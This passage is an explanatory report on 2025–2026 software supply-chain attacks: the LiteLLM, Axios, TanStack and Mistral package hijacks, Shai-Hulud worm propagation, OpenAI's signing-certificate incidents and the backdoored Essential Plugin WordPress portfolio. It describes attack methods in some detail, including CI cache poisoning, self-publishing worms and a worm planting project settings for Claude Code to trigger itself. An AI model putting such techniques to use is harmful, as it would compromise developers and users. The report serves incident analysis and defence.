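If any alarm went off when the protections were removed, nobody acted on it in the half an hour or more before the release. All of these faults have ordinary fixes, such as giving the agents a separate account with narrow permissions and setting up an alert that wakes someone.

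The failure to cancel the key was a management failure. LiteLLM's staff had found the leak, understood it and decided on the right response. They needed one person responsible for cancelling the key and another to check that it no longer worked, not a new security product. Old credentials left active had already contributed to the Ultralytics and Trivy attacks, and the Trivy lapse had harmed LiteLLM two months before it made much the same mistake.

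Relaxing the approval rule was also a management decision, and it seemed reasonable enough because users benefit from faster bug fixes. But LiteLLM could have released more often by registering a second physical device or naming more people who could use the first. Instead, it made the mistake of dropping the only part of the rule that someone with just a stolen token could not satisfy.

Giving the Agent Platform an owner's token was a technical error, but somebody should also have kept a list of every system that held owner credentials. The reforms after March concentrated on the release pipeline. The Agent Platform was outside that pipeline, but its token was powerful enough to take the pipeline over.

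Overall, the management failures look more serious, because cancelling the key in May would have stopped this attack whatever else was wrong. But there is also a good argument that the token's broad permissions mattered more. Developers often leak keys, and no company will catch every leak. If the agents' token had only let them propose changes, the same forgotten key would probably have caused a much smaller incident. That restriction would also protect LiteLLM against the next leak, even if nobody notices it.

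### What LiteLLM has changed since

LiteLLM immediately locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not touched. It treated every credential in the company as stolen. Jensen and Wang wrote that it was cancelling all tokens for internal systems and outside suppliers, not just those it had traced to the attack. This was disruptive but sensible, given that one overlooked key had caused the incident.

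On October 23, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. On November 15, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it switched to "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate for each signature. This leaves no permanent key for a thief to copy, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the genuine pipeline requested that signature.

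LiteLLM also changed how it distributes security fixes. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argued that AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into instructions for attacking anyone who has not yet installed it. The company would therefore share fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. The registry is now running. LiteLLM has since announced that the security firm Trail of Bits has finished examining its code in a programme run with OpenAI, and that the most serious of the resulting fixes will go to the registry first.

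This addresses accidental flaws in LiteLLM's code, which is a different problem from a hijacked release. It will also leave people who rely on the public version exposed to the worst flaws for longer, and an intruder in the private registry could study the fixes before those users receive them.

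## Axios and TanStack, spring 2026: two hijacks that reached OpenAI

On March 31, 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM hijack, attackers who had deceived the lead maintainer of Axios published two malicious versions of the package, which JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. On May 11, an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages for building web applications, without taking over any maintainer's account. Malicious code from both projects ran inside OpenAI.

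### Two weeks of deception

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, described the deception in a post-mortem. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces much of it.

About two weeks before the attack, someone contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company, which The Hacker News described as well known. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace where the channels contained LinkedIn posts and the members seemed to include the company's staff and several maintainers of other open-source projects. Saayman now presumes those profiles were fake.

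The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting, which a group of people appeared to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer. The attackers used it to get into his npm account.

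Saayman had two-factor authentication turned on. At first he could not explain the break-in and guessed that someone had used a recovery code (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). The trojan is a better explanation, because a second login factor stops a thief who tries a stolen password from another computer but does much less against someone who controls a machine where the owner is already logged in.

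It is less clear which credential the attackers used. Tafani-Dereeper, of the monitoring company Datadog, concluded from npm's records that they published directly from Saayman's logged-in account. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, refers instead to a stolen long-lived token. The attackers also changed the account's e-mail address to their own, which suggests that they controlled the whole account and not just a token.

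### Three hours on npm

On March 30, the attackers published a package called `plain-crypto-js`, a copy of the genuine `crypto-js` under a similar name. At 00:21 UTC on March 31, they released Axios 1.14.1. Axios's own code was identical to the previous version's, and the only meaningful change was a new dependency on `plain-crypto-js`.

Axios never used the new dependency, but npm installed it and automatically ran its installation script. The script downloaded the Windows, Mac or Linux version of the trojan. It then deleted itself and replaced the malicious description file with a harmless one, so a developer who inspected the package afterwards would have seen nothing odd. At about 01:00 the attackers released version 0.30.4 with the same dependency, which extended the attack to projects still using the older 0.x series.

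Outside observers noticed around the same time, and several people posted warnings on the project's GitHub page. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete the warnings. (At LiteLLM a week earlier, different attackers had closed a warning but left it readable.) Another Axios maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, began responding publicly at 01:38. DigitalBrainJS had fewer permissions than the hijacked account, so couldn't lock the attackers out or stop them from undoing repairs, and had to contact npm directly.

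npm removed both versions at 03:15, according to Saayman's timeline. Version 1.14.1 had been available for 2 hours and 54 minutes, and version 0.30.4 for about two and a quarter hours. Google and Datadog put the end five to ten minutes later.

Axios had already adopted trusted publishing for its 1.x series, but a maintainer could still publish directly, so npm accepted the fake version 1.14.1. Observers could spot the fake from its registry record, which listed Saayman's account as the publisher, while the record for the genuine 1.14.0 listed the project's build pipeline. The 0.x series still depended on a long-lived token, which Saayman cancelled afterwards.

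Mistakes in the trojan limited the harm. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux version sent the attackers a listing of the user's folders and then crashed if it was running in a container or an automated job, where many npm installs happen. The Windows version set itself to start at every login but never called its main routine. He reports no such fault in the Mac version.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Datadog found that the attack had affected several components it maintains.

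### Why Google blames North Korea

On the day of the Axios attack, Google attributed it to a group it then called UNC1069 and has since renamed MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as linked to North Korea, active since at least 2018 and motivated mainly by money.

Part of their evidence is that the trojan is an updated version of WAVESHAPER, a backdoor that Google had already tied to the group. Both versions contact their operators in the same way, identify themselves with the same unusual browser name and save further malware in the same temporary folders. Someone had also connected to the attackers' control server through a VPN machine that the group had used before, and the group's earlier operations had involved neighbouring servers.

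Either clue could mislead by itself, since criminals copy one another's code and many customers share a VPN. Together they make a fairly strong case. Saayman's account, published two days after the attribution, is also consistent with it. He noted that his experience resembled a method Google had already documented for this group, which involved impersonation and a staged meeting. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an imitator could have read the same description.

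Supply-chain attacks can yield enough money to justify spending two weeks on one maintainer. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News that North Korean hackers have historically used them to steal cryptocurrency. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case in which a different North Korean group reportedly deceived a developer at a cryptocurrency company, tampered with the company's software and stole assets worth about $1.4 billion from one of its customers.

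An unpaid volunteer could probably do little against an operation like this beyond publishing from a separate computer never used for video calls. Requiring a second maintainer to approve every release would have helped more, because the attackers would have had to deceive two people.

### OpenAI's signing certificate

During those three hours, an automated job in OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. A signing certificate lets a Mac confirm that a program comes from the developer it names. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. It also had access to the credentials for notarisation, a check in which Apple scans an application before the developer distributes it.

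OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, says the certificate was probably not taken, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors" that OpenAI does not name. Presumably the malware ran before the certificate arrived.

That argument is weaker against this trojan than against a program that copies whatever it can find and stops, because the trojan was built to keep running and check for new commands from its operators every 60 seconds. It could still have been active when the certificate arrived, unless it had crashed or the job had ended. OpenAI gave no times, so outsiders cannot judge how close the trojan came to taking the certificate.

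OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway, because anyone who had it could have made a fake ChatGPT application look genuine, while replacing it was mostly an inconvenience. The company hired an outside forensics firm, issued new versions of its Mac applications under a new certificate and worked with Apple to block further notarisation under the old one. It also reviewed everything notarised with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

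The old certificate stayed valid until May 8. OpenAI said that revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing older versions or opening them for the first time. Until then, a fake application would have lacked notarisation, and a Mac would have blocked it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. This looks like a reasonable compromise, though it relied on users heeding that warning.

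OpenAI named two settings as the root cause:

- The job selected a reusable add-on by a movable label, when it could have named one exact version of the code.
- The job had no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted Axios 1.14.1 within hours of its release.

Attackers had also used movable labels to redirect users of the Trivy scanner twelve days earlier. In the Axios attack, the missing waiting period was probably the more important fault. Pinning the add-on would not necessarily have pinned its dependencies, but a waiting period of even one day would have excluded both malicious versions.

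### How a worm spreads from package to package

The Axios attackers had to publish each malicious release themselves, but a worm can do this automatically. Shai-Hulud, a family of worms named after the sandworms in *Dune*, steals developers' publishing access and uses it to publish more copies of itself.

Microsoft's analysis of a version from August describes how the worm spreads. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the developer's computer for an npm publishing token and checks whether the token works without a second login factor. It looks up which packages the token can publish and downloads the latest release of each. It then adds itself to each package with an instruction to run during installation, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result.

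All ten packages are now infected but still work normally. Any project whose version rules allow small updates can receive one of them. If someone who installs one also maintains packages, the worm repeats the process with those packages. The worm's makers need no further access to the original victim, and removing the first infected package does not stop the copies.

The "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign began on April 29, 2026, according to the security company Socket, cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. It hit packages related to the business software company SAP before it reached TanStack. Socket suspects TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM hijack.

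*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the Shai-Hulud worm in four new npm releases in September, after a gap of 111 days. That month's version searched 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The TensorLake package hijacked in October also carried the worm.

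Victims also have to clean up in the right order. Some versions of this worm can leave behind a small program that watches a stolen GitHub token and destroys files when the token stops working, so cancelling every exposed credential at once, which is the best response to an ordinary theft, can trigger the damage. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, warns of this danger in the TensorLake case. Likhith therefore advises victims to remove the program before cancelling the tokens.

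### How the attacker entered TanStack

TanStack's build pipeline gave the worm its way in. Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a detailed post-mortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces in full. The attack had four stages:

1. On May 10 the attacker made a copy of TanStack's router project on GitHub and gave it an unrelated name, so that nobody would find it in a search for copies. The attacker added malicious code to it under the invented author name "claude", which had no connection with Anthropic's model.
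2. The next morning the attacker proposed a change to the genuine project. One of TanStack's automated checks held back and waited for a maintainer's approval, because the proposal came from a newcomer. Another check, which measured the size of the finished program, used a setting called `pull_request_target` and started without approval.
3. This second check built the attacker's code, which put tampered files into the project's cache. It saved them under the exact name that the release job would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, so it appeared to change nothing.
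4. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted somebody else's harmless bug fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered files. The attacker's code then searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived credential used in trusted publishing and sent its own releases straight to npm.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the malicious code had broken the project's tests.

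The person who wrote the size check had seen part of the danger, so they separated the check from more sensitive work and gave it read-only permissions. But GitHub saved the cache with an internal credential that those permissions did not cover.

Most of the attacker's methods were old. Tampering with a cache had worked against Ultralytics 17 months earlier, and the security researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack in 2024. The attacker's script for reading the machine's memory was a verbatim copy of one used in a March 2025 attack, including a comment that credited its source. According to saltdata, TanStack acknowledged that the pattern was known to be bad and took responsibility for missing it. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* explains that GitHub has since changed how the cache behaves in this situation. Other projects therefore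 no longer depend entirely on their maintainers knowing about the risk.

An outside researcher posted a full technical description at about 19:50. TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from that report. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky because they made the attack conspicuous, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

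Removing the packages was slow even after the warning. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, and nearly all of these had dependents. TanStack could mark the versions as unsafe, but it had to ask npm to delete the files.

The worm had already spread to other packages. By May 12, two security companies had counted at least 169 infected packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). The infected packages included 65 from the automation company UiPath, as well as guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking what AI models produce.

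### The malicious releases had valid attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and pipeline produced a release. The malicious TanStack versions had attestations, unlike the malicious Axios versions. NewMaxx calls the TanStack worm "SLSA-attested", after the standard that defines these attestations.

The attestations correctly identified TanStack's release job as the source of the releases, but they didn't show that the attacker's code had sent them from the wrong step. A user who required a valid attestation would have rejected Axios 1.14.1 and accepted the infected TanStack packages.

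According to saltdata, TanStack concluded that attestations and trusted publishing had "worked as advertised" but that the workflow around them was badly designed. That is fair, but users can rarely inspect the workflow of every project they depend on. Linsley noted that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the release job can publish, and nobody reviews the individual release. LiteLLM's customers faced much the same problem in October, when its genuine pipeline signed malware.

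### Mistral's Python package

Three and a half hours after the first malicious TanStack release, the worm was publishing under the name of the AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced this to one infected developer device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Mistral didn't say in the advisory which credential the worm used.

The harmful code in the nine malicious npm versions could never start because their installation script referred to a file that did not exist. The versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on May 11, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and npm removed them about three hours later.

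The Python release, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. Someone uploaded it to PyPI shortly after midnight UTC on May 12, and it stayed there for three to four hours. Mistral's developers had never released a version 2.4.6. The malicious code was in a file that Python reads whenever a program imports the package, and it ran only on Linux. It downloaded a second program, `transformers.pyz`, whose name resembles that of a popular AI library, and ran it in the background to collect credentials.

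A developer who installed version 2.4.6 but never imported it was therefore safe from this code. The trigger was narrower than that of the second malicious LiteLLM version, which ran whenever Python started. But most people install a package to import it, and AI services often run on Linux.

The malware could also destroy data. In a notice to reassure its own users, LiteLLM described a hidden branch that checked whether a machine seemed to be in certain regions. If so, there was a one-in-six chance that the malware would try to delete every file.

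PyPI quarantined the whole mistralai project, so for a while people couldn't download the clean versions either. Projects that had pinned an earlier version were not exposed to the malware.

Mistral's advisory does not mention an attestation for version 2.4.6, so it is unclear whether the release had one. If the worm used a publishing token from the developer's device, which is the simplest reading of Mistral's findings, the release probably had none. TanStack's valid attestations do not show whether version 2.4.6 had one, since the worm could publish in more than one way.

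### OpenAI's second incident

OpenAI revoked its old Mac certificate on schedule on May 8. Three days later the TanStack malware infected two of its employees' devices.

This time OpenAI confirmed that the malware had stolen a small amount of "credential material" from its internal code repositories. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited number of these repositories, which the two employees could use. The company found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, and no evidence of access to customer data, production systems or other code.

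The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows applications, and a later part of the statement also lists Android. OpenAI did not say outright whether the certificates were stolen. It replaced them all, and Mac users had to update their applications again, by June 12. It also isolated the two devices, ended the employees' login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

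After the Axios hijack, OpenAI had begun to protect the credentials in its build pipeline more strictly, set a minimum age for new packages and install software that checks packages' provenance. But it was introducing these controls in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. That is plausible, because researchers exposed the TanStack versions within half an hour of their release, so a minimum age could have blocked them. The provenance check alone might well have let them through.

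Forty-one days passed between the two attacks, which seems a long time to set a minimum package age, since that can take one line in a settings file. But Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some older package managers silently ignore the setting, so a large company must also find and update those. OpenAI could perhaps have protected the employees with access to signing certificates first.

The certificates arguably should not have been in the repositories. Google advises keeping signing keys in dedicated hardware or a secure vault. Suitable hardware signs files without releasing the key, so malware on an employee's laptop cannot copy the key. Such a device would have limited the damage even if the waiting period had failed.

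The TanStack attack also affected Grafana Labs, a large company that makes software for monitoring computer systems and that faced a ransom incident after the attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders got no further than the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

### The wave of August 4

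The next large outbreak, which StepSecurity named ChainDrop, began with the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained several small packages for storing temporary data. Most users don't know these packages, but a very large number of projects depend on them indirectly. One of them, keyv, has about 154 million downloads a week.

At 09:02 UTC on August 4, the attacker used Wray's account to add the worm to keyv's public source code. The attacker also wrote a test confirming that the malicious installation step was supposed to be there, and deleted the test about 20 minutes later. The project's own pipeline then published keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35 with a valid attestation. The attestation correctly identified the source code, but that code was malicious. Comparing the package with its source, the method that exposed the Ultralytics attack, would have shown no difference.

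Ten more of Wray's packages followed in the same way. The worm then spread by itself to 433 packages from other publishers, using credentials it had stolen from earlier victims. Microsoft found that many of these releases had no matching change in any public source code, so comparing the two could have caught them.

The August worm also targeted developers who use AI coding tools. It planted instructions in a project's settings for Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code. These were meant to start the worm when a developer opened the project in either tool, even if the developer never installed an npm package. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested both sets of instructions and found that only the ones for Visual Studio Code worked. The ones for Claude Code pointed to a folder where the worm had not been saved.

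Unit 42 also found a routine in the worm for OpenSearch, a search tool whose JavaScript package the May wave had already hit. If the worm was running inside that project's release job, it would obtain a publishing credential, produce a valid attestation and publish an infected version. Unit 42 did not see this routine run.

Version 12 of npm's installer, released in July, should have protected some developers because it no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default, and the infected packages relied on such a script. Microsoft advised everyone to upgrade.

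The first public warning appeared at 10:17, and npm began removing infected versions at 10:39. By 13:20, less than four hours after the worm began spreading, StepSecurity had counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions. IT Pro reports that Aikido also counted 444 packages, but 1,381 versions. The worm had republished dozens of old versions of some packages, and the two companies may have counted those republished versions differently.

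CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, puts the affected packages' combined downloads at two billion a month, which agrees with StepSecurity's figure of more than 450 million a week. Both figures reflect the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people will have downloaded an infected version in the hours before its removal. The direct evidence of infections is that Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way it stores stolen data.

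## Essential Plugin, 2025 to 2026: a software portfolio bought in order to plant a backdoor

In early 2025 someone paid a six-figure sum for Essential Plugin, a small Indian business that made more than 30 plugins for WordPress, the software behind roughly 43% of all websites. The new owner's first release contained a backdoor. The plugins were not AI tools, but this is the clearest documented case of someone buying trusted software to attack its users, and a buyer could do the same on the registries that AI developers use.

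The WordPress.org plugin directory does much the same job as PyPI or npm. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* argues that npm, PyPI, browser extension stores and the Visual Studio Code editor's marketplace face the same risk.

WordPress plugins differ from software packages in ways that affect the risk. Many WordPress sites install plugin updates automatically, while a new version of a Python package usually arrives only when someone builds or reinstalls a program, and pinning can keep it out altogether. WordPress.org can also push a repaired version onto websites, which PyPI cannot do for the machines that installed a package. But a plugin runs on a web server, whereas a package often runs on a developer's own computer as well. Kevin Riedl, a developer quoted by InfoQ, thinks this could make a malicious npm package more damaging.

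### A profitable business with falling sales

Minesh Shah sold the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses. According to Flippa's later case study, *From Plugin to Payday*, sales had surged during the pandemic and then dropped by 35–45% by late 2024. The business still brought in $91,667 that year, most of it profit, but Shah did not want to keep putting money into it.

Shah was about to accept an offer when Flippa found a second buyer, "Kris", who offered 30% more. Shah recalled Kris saying, "We want the assets, the traffic, the reputation." Flippa described Kris as an experienced buyer with a background in marketing for search engines, cryptocurrency and online gambling. The deal closed within six weeks of Kris's first message.

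Flippa did not publish the exact price. A Flippa listing that closely matches the business without naming it, and involved the same broker, shows a monthly profit of $5,806 and a price of 3.2 times yearly profit, or about $223,000, though the multiple may reflect the asking price. Flippa's staff had verified the listing's revenue, main expenses and traffic. These checks protect a buyer from a dishonest seller, the usual worry in such a sale, but they don't protect the software's users.

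Few people would have found the sale suspicious at the time. Plugins change hands regularly, and Flippa describes another, with about 6,000 active installations, whose eventual buyer made a firm offer within two days. A background in search marketing is also fairly normal for someone buying a web business, and it looks like a warning sign mainly in hindsight.

### Eight months of waiting

Most of the known dates come from Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, an investigation by the company's founder, Austin Ginder.

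| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kris buys Essential Plugin |
| May 12, 2025 | A new publishing account, `essentialplugin`, appears on WordPress.org |
| May 14 to 16, 2025 | The sellers' old account makes its last changes |
| August 8, 2025 | The new account's first release adds the backdoor |
| April 5 to 6, 2026 | The attacker activates the backdoor |
| April 7, 2026 | WordPress.org permanently closes all 31 plugins |
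| April 8, 2026 | WordPress.org forces an update onto affected sites |

The change note for the August release read "Check compatibility with WordPress version 6.8.2." Ginder compared old copies of one plugin, Countdown Timer Ultimate, and found that the release added 191 lines of code. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, dates the malicious code to September, perhaps because some other plugins received it later.

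The new owner put the code in a module that had collected usage statistics for years, with site owners' permission. Patchstack's analysis shows how it worked:

1. The code opened an address on each website that anyone could contact without logging in.
2. When someone did so, the plugin asked a server at `analytics.essentialplugin.com` for what looked like version information.
3. The plugin turned the server's reply into an object, a bundle of named values, without checking whether the contents were safe.
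4. A further routine could then run a command, taking both the command's name and its inputs from those values.

In the published code, the default command was `update_option`, which saves a WordPress setting. But the server could replace it with `file_put_contents`, which writes a file, and supply the file's name and contents. Whoever controlled the server could therefore put any program on the website. Until April the server sent normal replies, so a scan of a site for the effects of an attack would have found none.

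When the attacker activated the backdoor, it downloaded a file called `wp-comments-posts.php`, which differs by one letter from the name of a genuine WordPress file, `wp-comments-post.php`. The malicious file then added about six kilobytes of code to `wp-config.php`, which holds a site's main settings. This code fetched spam links and fake pages and showed them only to Google's crawler, the program that reads websites for the search engine, so owners who looked at their own sites saw nothing unusual.

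Waiting eight months probably cost the buyer little, because the business came with paying customers. At the listing's profit rate, it would have earned about $46,000 in that time, although sales had been falling. The wait also meant that a rule such as PyPI's recommended three-day waiting period would not have helped, because this release was public for 242 days before WordPress.org closed the plugins.

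The evidence that Kris bought the business to plant the backdoor is strong but circumstantial, and is mainly that the new account's first release contained it. Patchstack and Wordfence (2026), another WordPress security company, say that a malicious buyer planted it. No public account establishes who Kris is. Flippa's listing gives the buyer's location as Malta, but in late August the registration of Essential Plugin's web domain changed to the name "Kim Schmidt" and an address in Zurich.

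### How many websites were at risk

InfoQ puts the portfolio at 400,000 installations. Patchstack's active-installation counts for 22 affected plugins add up to about 180,000. Each count is a minimum, so the true total is somewhat higher. But a website that used three of the plugins is counted three times, so the number of separate sites could well be lower.

The larger figure may include plugins missing from Patchstack's list and installations that people had since removed, but InfoQ gives no breakdown. Patchstack's total is the better guide because a plugin deleted years ago could not have received the backdoor.

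Webhosting.today (2026) gives an even lower figure, reporting that the backdoor activated against more than 20,000 sites. Countdown Timer Ultimate alone had more than 20,000 active installations, so this figure may be that plugin's count mistaken for the total.

None of these figures shows how many sites the attacker infected. Ginder found Essential Plugin products on 22 customers' websites, and mySites.guru's *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker* reports "dozens" of affected sites among the company's customers. These are small samples from two companies that look after websites, and having one of the plugins installed does not prove that a site received the spam code.

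Not every plugin had the backdoor, although several headlines say otherwise. WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins, but Wordfence lists only 21 with the backdoor, and Ginder found at least one without the module that contained it. Closing the whole portfolio still made sense, because the same account could have added the backdoor to the remaining plugins at any time.

### Why the checks did not stop the buyer

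Under WordPress.org's procedure, *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*, the owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users can transfer it without help. Owners of larger plugins e-mail the Plugins Team, which, according to mySites.guru, confirms that the request is genuine. The seller of Essential Plugin did want to sell, so a transfer request would have been genuine.

mySites.guru adds that WordPress.org did not vet the buyer, review the new owner's first release or tell existing users about the change. The buyer owned the publishing account, so stricter login checks would have made no difference.

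The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* contrasts WordPress with npm and PyPI, which have added login requirements, provenance attestations and automated scanning. Scanning might have found the backdoor, but login requirements and attestations would not have stopped this buyer. As with keyv in August, the malicious code was in the public repository, so an attestation would have been valid, and comparing the release with its source would have shown no difference.

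In November 2020, long before the attack, a WordPress user, ianatkins, proposed telling users when a plugin changes owners. *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership* suggested a message on the plugin's public page and another in the website's control panel after the new owner's first release. Its example was Members, a plugin that started as a simple tool for developers. After an honest sale, the new owner used it to promote a paid product, and ianatkins took a while to work out why it had changed.

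A member of the Plugins Team, Ipstenu, supported the idea but doubted it would catch everything. WordPress.org already recorded new publishing accounts and changes of owner internally. But if someone sells a whole company, including its WordPress.org account, the records show no change. Ipstenu guessed that notices would cover "MAYBE half" of ownership changes.

That is a good reason not to rely on notices, but they would still be worth having. Essential Plugin was sold as a company, but the buyer created a new account and the old one stopped publishing, so WordPress.org could have detected the change. The request was still open in late April 2026, after the attack.

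Since 2022, WordPress.org has required owners of a small group of plugins, its featured and beta plugins, to ask the Plugins Team before changing who owns them or can publish them. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* quotes the reason given, the potential for abuse if the new owner "turns out to be malicious."

A notice in May 2025 would have given users almost three months to react before the backdoor appeared. Many would probably have ignored it, because most sales are harmless and a company that looks after hundreds of websites would see such notices often. A careful review of the new owner's first release would have been more useful. mySites.guru says the two measures together would have caught the attack, but admits that its own code-reading tool might have missed the backdoor. A more patient buyer could also get around a review of only the first release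 by publishing a harmless update first.

### Why cleaning up was hard

WordPress.org's forced update disabled the backdoor within about three days of its activation. The update did not remove the code the attacker had already added to `wp-config.php`, so infected sites kept serving spam to Google.

An owner could easily miss that code because the attacker had placed it on the same line as a normal instruction near the end of the file. The code found its control server through an Ethereum smart contract, a small program stored on a public blockchain. Investigators can normally cut malware off by getting its web domain shut down, but this attacker could enter a new domain in the contract, and every infected site would find it.

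Ginder learned of the attack from a client who had seen a warning from the Plugins Team in a website's control panel. News reports credited Ginder with discovering it, but WordPress.org had clearly found the problem already, and Wordfence's record credits two other researchers. Ginder's main contribution was to work out what had happened afterwards. Daily backups showed that one site's `wp-config.php` had grown from 3,345 bytes to 9,540 between April 6 and April 7. Further evidence narrowed the infection to a period of 6 hours and 44 minutes on April 6. (The Next Web treats this as the period of the whole attack, but it applies only to that site.)

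Wordfence rates the backdoor 9.8 out of 10 for severity, lists the plugins as patched and advises users to install the new versions. Updating fixes the backdoor, but an owner who does nothing else could mistake an infected site for a clean one. mySites.guru advises owners to repair `wp-config.php`, delete the fake comments file, search for other malware and change all administrator passwords. Owners also need to replace the plugins, because WordPress.org has closed them permanently and they will get no more security fixes.

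### What WordPress.org changed

On June 5, 2026, WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg announced that new plugin releases would wait up to 24 hours before websites installed them automatically. The delay was meant to leave time for a review, much of it by AI. The announcement, *Protect The Shire* (2026), mentioned the Essential Plugin case, in which owners had "unknowingly sold" good plugins to someone with malicious intent.

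Such a delay also holds back security fixes. webhosting.today cites a Patchstack finding that attackers exploit about half of serious WordPress flaws within 24 hours. WordPress.org has since shortened the delay to six hours.

In September it made the review automatic. *Automated security review for plugin releases* (Perez, 2026) explains that several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes in each release during the delay. If their combined risk score is high enough, the system blocks the release without waiting for staff. An accidental flaw can score as high as deliberate malware.

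Some evidence suggests that this works. On July 28 someone added a backdoor to a video plugin with about 20,000 active installations. WordPress.org's review gave the release a high risk score, and Wordfence's AI system identified the backdoor less than two hours after it appeared. The release was still in its waiting period and never reached websites through the update system.

The delay alone would not have stopped the Essential Plugin release, but the review might have. The code let a remote server choose which command to run, a well-known danger, and Ginder called this case a textbook example. But a reviewer would have had to recognise the danger in code written to look like a version check. As WordPress.org describes them, neither measure includes notifying users when a plugin has changed hands.

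### Other projects that turned malicious after a sale

The method had been used before. In 2017 a buyer using the name "Daley Tias" bought Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, and used it to insert payday loan advertisements. Anchor Hosting says the same buyer compromised at least nine plugins this way. Display Widgets cost $15,000, or about 7.5 cents per installation. Essential Plugin cost more than a dollar per active installation, if the estimates above are right, but it was also a business with an income.

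About a week before reporting on Essential Plugin, Ginder described how Widget Logic, another trusted plugin, became malicious under a new owner.

Browser extensions carry the same risk because browsers update them automatically. QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching images on the screen, changed owners at the start of February 2026 and received a malicious update about two weeks later, but its search function kept working. An extension can often read the pages a user visits, including pages where the user is logged in, so even an extension with few users can be worth buying for an attacker.

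Hostile purchases are best documented for WordPress plugins and browser extensions. InfoQ's examples from other kinds of software, event-stream and XZ Utils, are projects whose maintainers handed over control without payment. The danger of a hostile sale for AI packages and agent tools is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because registries let a new owner publish under the old name and many small AI projects earn little or nothing. A hostile buyer of an AI package would probably want the access it could give to model keys and cloud accounts, rather than a collection of websites to use for search spam.

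### When AI companies buy developer tools

AI companies also buy software that many other developers depend on, but they do it openly. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that it was acquiring Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs and installing npm packages. Anthropic's Claude Code already relied on Bun. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to acquire Astral, the company behind uv, a fast alternative to pip, and Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes.

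Users of these tools knew who the buyer was and could read its reasons. They could also inspect the source code, and the tools' open-source licences let anyone continue an independent copy if the new owner neglects them. This offers less protection against a bad release, because the buyer keeps the original name and the right to publish under it, and existing users keep receiving the buyer's versions until they switch. Essential Plugin's source code was also public, and the backdoor stayed in it for eight months.

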